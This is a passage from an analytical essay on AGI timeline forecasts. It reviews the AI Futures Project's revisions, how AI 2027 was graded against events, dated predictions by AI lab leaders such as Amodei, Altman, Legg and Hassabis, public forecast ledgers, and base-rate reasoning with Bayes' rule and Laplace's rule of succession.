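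Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Nobody has tested her estimates of the computing power AGI needs, because nobody has built AGI. Crox's date of 2030 depends on similar estimates, and its agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm it. The retrospective's author also helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether early dates look right.

### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

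In 2021 Kokotajlo published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" account of the following four years. *AI 2027* was the promised sequel. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the sequel's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The authors included detail because they thought it was useful, though they accepted that it made the story less likely to come true.

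Two versions of the April 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Lifland's own estimate was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he couldn't identify. The AI Futures Project has since collected both men's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row below uses the shift of about 1.5 years reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

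| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
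| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The first two figures for Kokotajlo are reconstructed from the probability he gave for 2040, and the November 2020 figure concerned a "point of no return".

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen faster growth in METR's time horizon (the length of task AI can complete), and coding agents had become much more popular.

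In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly and changed their preferred method. They had relied on the time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. If the present speed-up is *U*, the speed-up from an automated coder is *A*, and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

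*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. If AI now made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR found in a study, the wait would be about 33 months. METR thought its study underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, but they may have overestimated it.

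The largest recent revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's previous median was around 2030. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, the authors' probabilities of arrival before 2028 now ranged from 35% to 65%.

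METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Their August model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive among the three authors.

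Raising METR's figure of 2 to the power 0.8 gives about 1.7, which matches the forecasters' number. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top, so the size of the surprise depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate. Most of the forecasters' extrapolations pointed to 2027, but one based on staff members' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. They couldn't say with much confidence why the model had been wrong.

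### The authors' grades for their own scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what had happened and concluded that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They also published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
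| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading lab | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They judged that computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run, and so were most of the events they had described. The 65% figure comes from averaging across categories, while averaging across individual predictions gave 75%, and the median of those predictions was 84%.

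A grade for pace can also be converted into a date. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding about 21 months after publication, around the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65), until late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the date to mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

In July they added a note that new data suggested a pace nearer 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The later figures cover a different set of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped old items from the evaluation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest. Some of the apparent improvement may come from this change in what they counted. They also acknowledged new misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, labs' security was probably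 weaker than in the scenario, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's review from autumn 2025, was more favourable. It found that the scenario's August predictions had come true by the end of September, about a month late. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six months, a pace of about 83%. But the review called these the easiest predictions to verify, and a one-month delay is weak evidence about the pace over three years.

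Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, raised a more serious objection to the 65% figure. It argued that most of the figure came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's contribution to research, which drives the rest of the scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. A reply defending the scenario pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had given another reason for the low score. They now thought AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed in the scenario.

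By November, their reading of METR's report put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario, though nine months earlier it had looked further behind than any other quantity. Either research sped up dramatically in 2026, at least one of the estimates was badly wrong, or both.

### Criticism of the scenario and the publicity

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated his earlier verdict that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He allowed that events might follow it but thought it far more likely that they wouldn't. He also objected to its influence. Vice President Vance had mentioned it, podcasts had promoted it without including critics, and in Marcus's view it worked as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the belief that AGI is near.

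The authors have said that they were never confident about 2027, and their median forecasts at publication support this. But that doesn't fully answer Marcus's criticism of the publicity, because the scenario had the date in its title.

The charge that the scenario serves as marketing is harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, which investors in AI labs probably wouldn't welcome, but a warning can still persuade investors that the technology is valuable. Marcus offers no direct evidence that the scenario changed investment or White House policy. He was also quick to treat Kokotajlo's later dates as a concession that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and a year later his forecast was close to 2027 again.

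Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the model using data OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside their companies. He finds that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could handle more than 100-fold. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied, so the gap was widening.

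Part of the gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's task lengths assume a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, and also that the scenario's authors had expected benchmark tasks to differ from real ones. Even if the difference in units explains a tenfold error, the forecast was still wrong by that much. The objection applies less to the November forecast, because the authors had already stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, AI's contribution may be smaller than the 80% that METR guessed.

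### Learning or noise

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Lifland's revisions up to April 2025 don't seem to fit this, since his median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, the chance of five earlier moves in a row would be 1 in 32.

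Lifland's own notes suggest a reason. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI are selected for believing in them. By July 2022 he admitted that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks. He seems to have been learning, but too slowly. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says many people who revised their forecasts sharply after METR's report had also been learning too slowly. He also thinks some overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

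Kokotajlo's record is harder to interpret. His median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, moved to the end of 2030 over the next year, and then moved most of the way back. He would have ended up with nearly the same date if he had ignored the news in between. But the later dates followed specific evidence, including a slowdown in gains from pretraining and Lifland's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, so the revisions may have been reasonable even though they nearly cancelled out.

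If a forecaster publishes probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, readers can test whether the revisions are reactions to noise. The uncertainty in a probability *p* can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*). For a forecaster who uses evidence well, the squared changes in *p* should add up, on average, to the fall in that uncertainty. If a forecaster moves from 30% to 50% and back three times, the six squared changes add up to 6 × 0.2² = 0.24, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen because the forecast is back at 30%. One such record could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions would mean that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

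This test requires more than a list of medians. The AI Futures Project also publishes full distributions, but since August 2026 its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts left unclear whether they allowed for governments slowing it down. The project has also changed its headline milestone, first from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, then to a superhuman AI researcher. Each change has a sensible explanation, but together they make it harder to tell how much the forecasters have learned.

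More data doesn't always narrow a forecast. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project expected its uncertainty to shrink, on average, over a year, but thought it could grow if AGI began to look further away, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

### What readers can correct

Cotra published the steps behind her forecast of 2052, so Crox could replace the wrong rates and get a new date while keeping the rest. If she had published only the date, nobody could have used Epoch AI's data on algorithms to update her forecast.

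In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo changed two inputs. He cut the doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. With his old inputs and steady doubling, the horizon would take about 66 months to grow from METR's 1.5 hours to three working years of 2,000 hours each. The faster doubling time cuts this to 48 months, and the lower requirement cuts it further, to about 42. Progress speeds up in his full model, so its dates are earlier, but in this simple version the doubling time mattered about three times as much as the requirement. The new doubling time was also better supported, since METR had measured it, while he lowered the requirement because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

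But publishing the steps doesn't make the inputs independent. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave almost the same answer. The same few people had chosen the numbers for all three, and they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, according to a note in the update. Readers who distrust those choices can enter their own numbers on the project's website.

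Anyone can repeat the November forecast's calculation from METR's estimate to a date in 2027, but they can't check whether the estimate is sound, because Anthropic redacted the data that would show this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, is far more alarmed than she was in 2020, and has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But she agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

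## Dated predictions by AI labs and their leaders

Several deadlines that AI lab leaders named have passed, so some concrete evidence about the labs' foresight is already public. A claim counts here only if someone at an AI lab made it before anyone knew the outcome, it gave a date or a range of years, and its wording survives in a transcript, a document or a direct quotation. If the speaker defined the event, that definition determines whether the prediction came true. The one exception to the date requirement is a forecast that something would *never* happen, because a single counterexample can refute it.

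Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, quotes dozens of dated predictions and grades those whose dates have passed. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, closely examines a single prediction.

### Claims that have come due

| Speaker | Made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | December 2011 | A "proto-AGI" with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Missed by more than two years | Forum readers |
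| Yann LeCun, Meta | January 2022 | Models trained on text will never learn some everyday physics | None ("never") | Wrong within about two years | No formal judge |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Early 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | Taylor |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague to score | None |
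| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Redwood Research, Taylor |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | AI writes most of the code for some of Meta's own projects | Autumn 2026 | Apparently no public figure | None |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | 2025 | Models work on their own for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success | METR's measurements |
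| OpenAI | 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met | OpenAI, and in effect a rival |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |

Four of the nine claims were wrong and three count as met, though OpenAI was the only judge of one of them. Nobody can score the other two. All nine are claims that people happened to remember, so the count isn't an estimate of how often labs are right.

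Legg missed by a fairly small margin. By the end of 2019, researchers had built separate systems with rudimentary versions of each ability he listed, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, came close in 2022, though it couldn't process audio. An eight-year forecast that is off by two or three years is more accurate than most of the older predictions in the archives.

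In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Companies did release products they called agents, but the evidence on output is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added began to climb in 2025. But the AI Prophecy Index, a public ledger of forecasts, cites a METR trial from July 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks and worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. Since Altman said only that agents "may" do this, neither result could prove him wrong.

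Schrittwieser did not specify a success rate. METR estimated that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours, but only half the time. At an 80% success rate, the longest tasks METR had reported by May took people 3.1 hours. His forecast therefore came true early at a 50% success rate but failed at 80%.

### Which code?

On 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Many later accounts left out his caveat that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

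He didn't say whose code he meant, or what counts as code. The Information took him to mean all code everywhere. Redwood Research charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's code. It estimated the share about seven months after the claim, using public statements and private conversations with staff. The figures for other companies come from Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard.

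| Reading of "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Over 30% of new code at Google, 20–30% at Microsoft | Missed by a wide margin |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | Missed |
| Everything useful at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Arguable |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Met |

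Amodei interpreted his prediction favourably. In September 2025, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month, he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but qualified this to "on many teams" when Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code. Journalists reported his first answer. Redwood Research was more troubled by his failure to correct it than by the missed prediction, because Anthropic's safety plans depend partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

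Other verdicts on the claim vary. Intelligibberish marked it "FAILED", and Taylor called it false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blogger who had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei's remarks were too facile but not otherwise wrong.

Redwood Research also tried to quantify the error. A forecast of "three to six months" suggests a median of about 4.5 months, which the group took to mean roughly a 65% chance within six months. On that assumption, the Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The group thought its own scepticism would have beaten Amodei's forecast by a little over one bit, which means it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability he did.

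Later figures suggest that AI's share of code rose as Amodei predicted, but more slowly. In May 2026, 14 months after the claim, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. If that was still below 90%, the threshold took at least three times as long to reach as his implied median. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news feed attached to another public ledger, quotes Anthropic as merging over 30,000 changes a day in September, up from around 2,500 in May. If people wrote a fifth of the changes in May, or 500 a day, and kept up that pace, their share in September would have been under 2%. This estimate is rough because changes differ in size, but it suggests that Amodei's prediction of AI writing "essentially all of the code" may have come true at Anthropic about six months late.

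Even a correct forecast would have been less informative than it seemed. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of code. A reader replied that so small a gain would be surprising, because good companies review the code they merge. The reader expected at least a fourfold gain, which matches the speed-up Anthropic's own staff reported, though their figure may be too high.

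Amodei has since told Patel in an interview that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction that coding took. An error of that size is small for the long trend he was describing, but allowing the same margin on his code claim would have made it almost certain to count as correct.

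### What counts as an intern

OpenAI's wording was more cautious than much of the coverage implied. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman as saying in October 2025, "We think it is plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. "Plausible" could mean 30% or 70%, but the headline quoted in the first section presented the March 2028 researcher as something OpenAI "will have".

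The intern was also loosely described. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), a trade article that draws on MIT Technology Review, described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, which requires neither autonomy nor discoveries. The article may have added those requirements, but OpenAI hadn't published a test that would have settled whether they applied.

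OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That might satisfy a supervisor who expects to check on an intern every afternoon, but not one who wants to leave the intern alone with a problem for several days.

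An outside measurement makes OpenAI's claim more believable. METR found that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, or two working days, with 50% success. If OpenAI's models were comparable by September, some could probably finish tasks of "a few days" some of the time. But METR tests software tasks with clear success criteria, which research tasks often lack.

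OpenAI's count of agent-workdays isn't enough to answer the question either, because it measures only the amount of work. Gear Live suggests watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than it used to. That would be harder to fake, but a lab that delayed a release for safety reasons would fail the test even if its research intern were excellent.

OpenAI could avoid the same argument in March 2028 by asking outside researchers now to choose and seal 20 unpublished research problems, and to set how many the system must solve and how much help it may have. Someone other than OpenAI would then grade the answers.

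### Goals and predictions

A research target differs from a forecast about the world because the lab can work to meet it. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI refocused its entire research operation on the automated researcher. OpenAI also chose when to declare success. Meeting the September deadline is therefore better evidence of what the company can build when it tries than of its leaders' ability to predict when AGI will arrive.

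Anthropic also has some control over Claude's share of its code. Staff may use Claude for more of their code to learn how to use it or to test their own product, which would raise the share without making the engineers much faster. Amodei had far less influence over how much code AI wrote at Google or Microsoft, so his claim is a better test of his foresight if it is read as covering other companies.

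Labs can also miss a goal on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If the industry took his advice, OpenAI might miss its March 2028 goal without having misjudged the technology. Anyone who later scores that goal as missed should also record why.

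OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was closer to a real prediction. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took it for granted that AI was solving Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and said this wasn't enough to count as AGI. OpenAI later credited one of its models with answers to long-standing mathematical problems, so its forecast for 2026 now looks too modest.

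### Dates that are still open

Most of the labs' claims about AGI itself can't be graded yet.

| Speaker | Made | Claim | Deadline | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2025 | Digital superintelligence "for sure" | End of 2026 | Smarter than any human at anything |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Four listed abilities |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No published test |
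| Legg | 2011, since updated | 50% chance of AGI, reportedly 65% since November 2026 | 2028 | Tests plus months of searching for weaknesses |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI will "probably" be developed | January 2029, when the US presidential term ends | No definition in the quotation |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields, with 70–80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 | Doing any remote work that people do |
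| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Possibly his definition from January 2026 |
| LeCun | January 2025 | Today's language models will no longer be the core of AI systems | January 2030 | What leading systems are built on |

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different dates in the same month. The company's submission to the White House expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described much the same capabilities, including work on tasks that last for weeks, but said they would take "another two years, three years, maybe four years". His earliest date was therefore about the same as the company's latest. His forecast was more informative because he gave a confidence of 70 or 80 percent. He also said that people would spend the next ten years laughing at him if progress stopped.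 At 75% confidence, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

The submission is unusually specific about what powerful AI can do. Such a system must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface available to someone doing digital work, reason autonomously through complex tasks over "hours, days, or even weeks", and interact with the physical world. By June 2026, Anthropic was writing that in 2027 AI might be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend held. It also saw large gaps between Claude and people in the judgment needed to choose goals. On that evidence, late 2026 looked too early for powerful AI. But a lenient reader might accept a system that works for only hours or days, because the submission says "or even weeks". Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would admit a miss late, if at all, instead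 of revising the forecast during 2026.

Musk has pushed back his predicted dates as they approached. In early 2024, he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025, he expected superintelligence that year or "next year for sure". At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might surpass any human by the end of the year, and would do so no later than 2027. Read literally, "for sure" means 100%, so his Brier score on that claim will be 1, the worst possible, if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. Taylor graded the 2024 claim "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. For example, people could disagree for years about whether a system that beats every mathematician but fails at household chores is smarter than any human.

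Legg, by contrast, has kept his date. In December 2011, he described a distribution with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, and elsewhere gave 2028 as the 50% point. The two forecasts differ slightly because the median of a distribution with a long right tail falls a little before its mean. In 2025, he said his date implied a 50% chance of AGI within three years. The next section discusses what it means for a forecast date to stay fixed as the years pass.

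Legg now describes the event more precisely than he used to. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. A headline that leaves out "minimal" therefore wrongly moves his forecast for full AGI from the early 2030s to 2028. Legg also proposes a test in which a system would have to pass a full set of typical human tasks, and then teams with complete access to its workings would spend months looking for tasks it fails. A system finished late in 2028 might not pass until 2029, so even this forecast needs a rule about which date counts.

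In September 2026, Legg was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He reportedly moved to 65% two months later.

Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has moved his range back and forth.

| When he spoke | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | As soon as ten years | 2034 or later |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
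| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Spring 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

In October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His range did move nearer in 2026, but it had moved later during 2025. AGI in any year from 2028 to 2036 would fall within at least one of his ranges, so scoring him fairly requires recording each range when he gives it. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to treat every change in his tone as a change in belief.

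Hassabis may also have changed his definition of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares his January and spring statements. In January, Hassabis said AGI would need *all* human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. If he still meant all of that in October, the earliest year in his range moved from 2031 to 2028 in nine months. If he meant something easier, his beliefs may have changed much less. Marcus shares the strict definition, prefers the later dates and expects no AGI this decade.

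Some statements only look like forecasts. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He meant how much progress AI had made, but the headline of R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* is easy to mistake for a probability. He also expected AGI "within the next couple years", which is closer to a forecast. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

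### Sceptics inside the labs

People at the labs have also underestimated progress. In January 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about two years, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Models had learned more from text than he expected, though he could reply that describing a moving table in words isn't the same as understanding physics, and that newer models also learn from images.

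His claim of January 2025 is easier to score. He predicted that within about five years, nobody sensible would use today's language models as the central component of an AI system. If the leading systems in 2030 still have a large language model at their core, he will have been wrong, whether or not AGI has arrived. People will probably disagree about hybrid systems.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found the lab Safe Superintelligence, has said that AI able to learn as well as a human is "five to twenty" years away. A range that wide is honest, but it will be wrong only if such AI arrives before about 2030 or after about 2045. Sceptics inside the labs often give wide ranges like this. Because these are hard to prove wrong, a tally of failed predictions will contain more optimists than sceptics even if both groups have equally good judgment.

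### Public ledgers and what they miss

Several websites now score AGI forecasts, and some do it badly. AGIRecord has closed Legg's 2011 forecast and marked it incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI, but he had given only a 10% chance of it arriving by then. The Brier score for that part of his forecast is 0.1², or 0.01, which is excellent, and the date by which he gave it a 50% chance hasn't arrived yet.

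The AI Prophecy Index discloses that its verdicts are "AI-assisted" and asks readers to check the sources, with good reason. It marks as confirmed a prediction that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, based on the combined revenue of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. Those businesses also rent out ordinary storage and computing, so the total of over $270 billion doesn't show how much came from AI.

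AI Forecast Ledger attaches news items to the claims it tracks but doesn't treat them as grades. When Hassabis shortened his timeline to two or three years, it described this as consistent with his earlier range of five to ten years, "but toward the near end". Counted from October 2026, the new timeline ends by October 2029. The earlier range, which he gave in December 2025 or January 2026, doesn't begin until at least December 2030.

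The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. It ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following one. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The report grades itself, but it does so on a fixed schedule and publishes its failures, which no major lab appears to do. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were safe, and the report gives no probabilities, so the rate doesn't show whether it is calibrated.

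Taylor found that the predictions she could evaluate for 2025 mostly overestimated AI. She warns that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. One of her own predictions, made in 2023, underestimated AI. She expected that in 2025 it would still fail at a certain type of word puzzle, or something close to it.

Press coverage narrows the sample further. A few minutes before his claim about code, in the same talk, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's next level of dangerous capability, ASL-3, during 2025. That May, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for a new model as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. This less dramatic forecast turned out reasonably well, but Taylor's long list includes only the one about code, so anyone who judged Amodei's foresight from the ledgers would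 see only the miss.

Harsh scoring could also make lab leaders stop giving dates. Redwood Research worried that its verdict on Amodei would have this effect, and said it would make a point of praising chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions. It asked Anthropic for forecasts for the next three to 12 months, with clear criteria, on questions such as which engineering tasks AI will do unaided and how much AI will speed up the company's engineers. For now, Redwood is inclined to believe precise figures in Anthropic's official documents and to give little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks.

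## Using base rates and track records to judge a lab's claim

Redwood Research's habit of believing a lab's precise figures over its executives' offhand remarks is sensible, but it doesn't tell a reader how far a claim like "AGI within two years" should move them. Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Take the odds of the event before the lab made its claim, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the claim is if it is true than if it is false:

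new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. A claim with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise those odds to 1, which is a 50% chance. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the inputs. Inputs labeled "illustrative" below are invented to show how the method works.

### The record of long-range forecasts

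The accuracy of past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead is an obvious source of starting odds. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied such forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. In most cases nobody could compare the forecasts with a simple baseline method, so a correct forecast might only mean that the question was easy.

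We therefore have no trustworthy base rate, such as "30% of such forecasts come true", to start from. Open Philanthropy planned to keep making probabilistic long-range forecasts about its own work so that it might eventually learn how accurate they were. A commenter on *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* objected that the title's question was too general to have a yes-or-no answer, which seems right. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but their success has no bearing on AGI, so AGI needs its own base rate.

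### Seventy years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tries to estimate a base rate for AGI from very little information. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

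The simplest version of his answer treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N*, and *n* years have since passed without AGI, the chance in the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*),

and the chance within the next *k* years is

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Laplace's rule of succession sets *N* at 2. Laplace devised it for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, it gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success and the first ten years a 91% chance. Davidson considers this absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The results also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99%.

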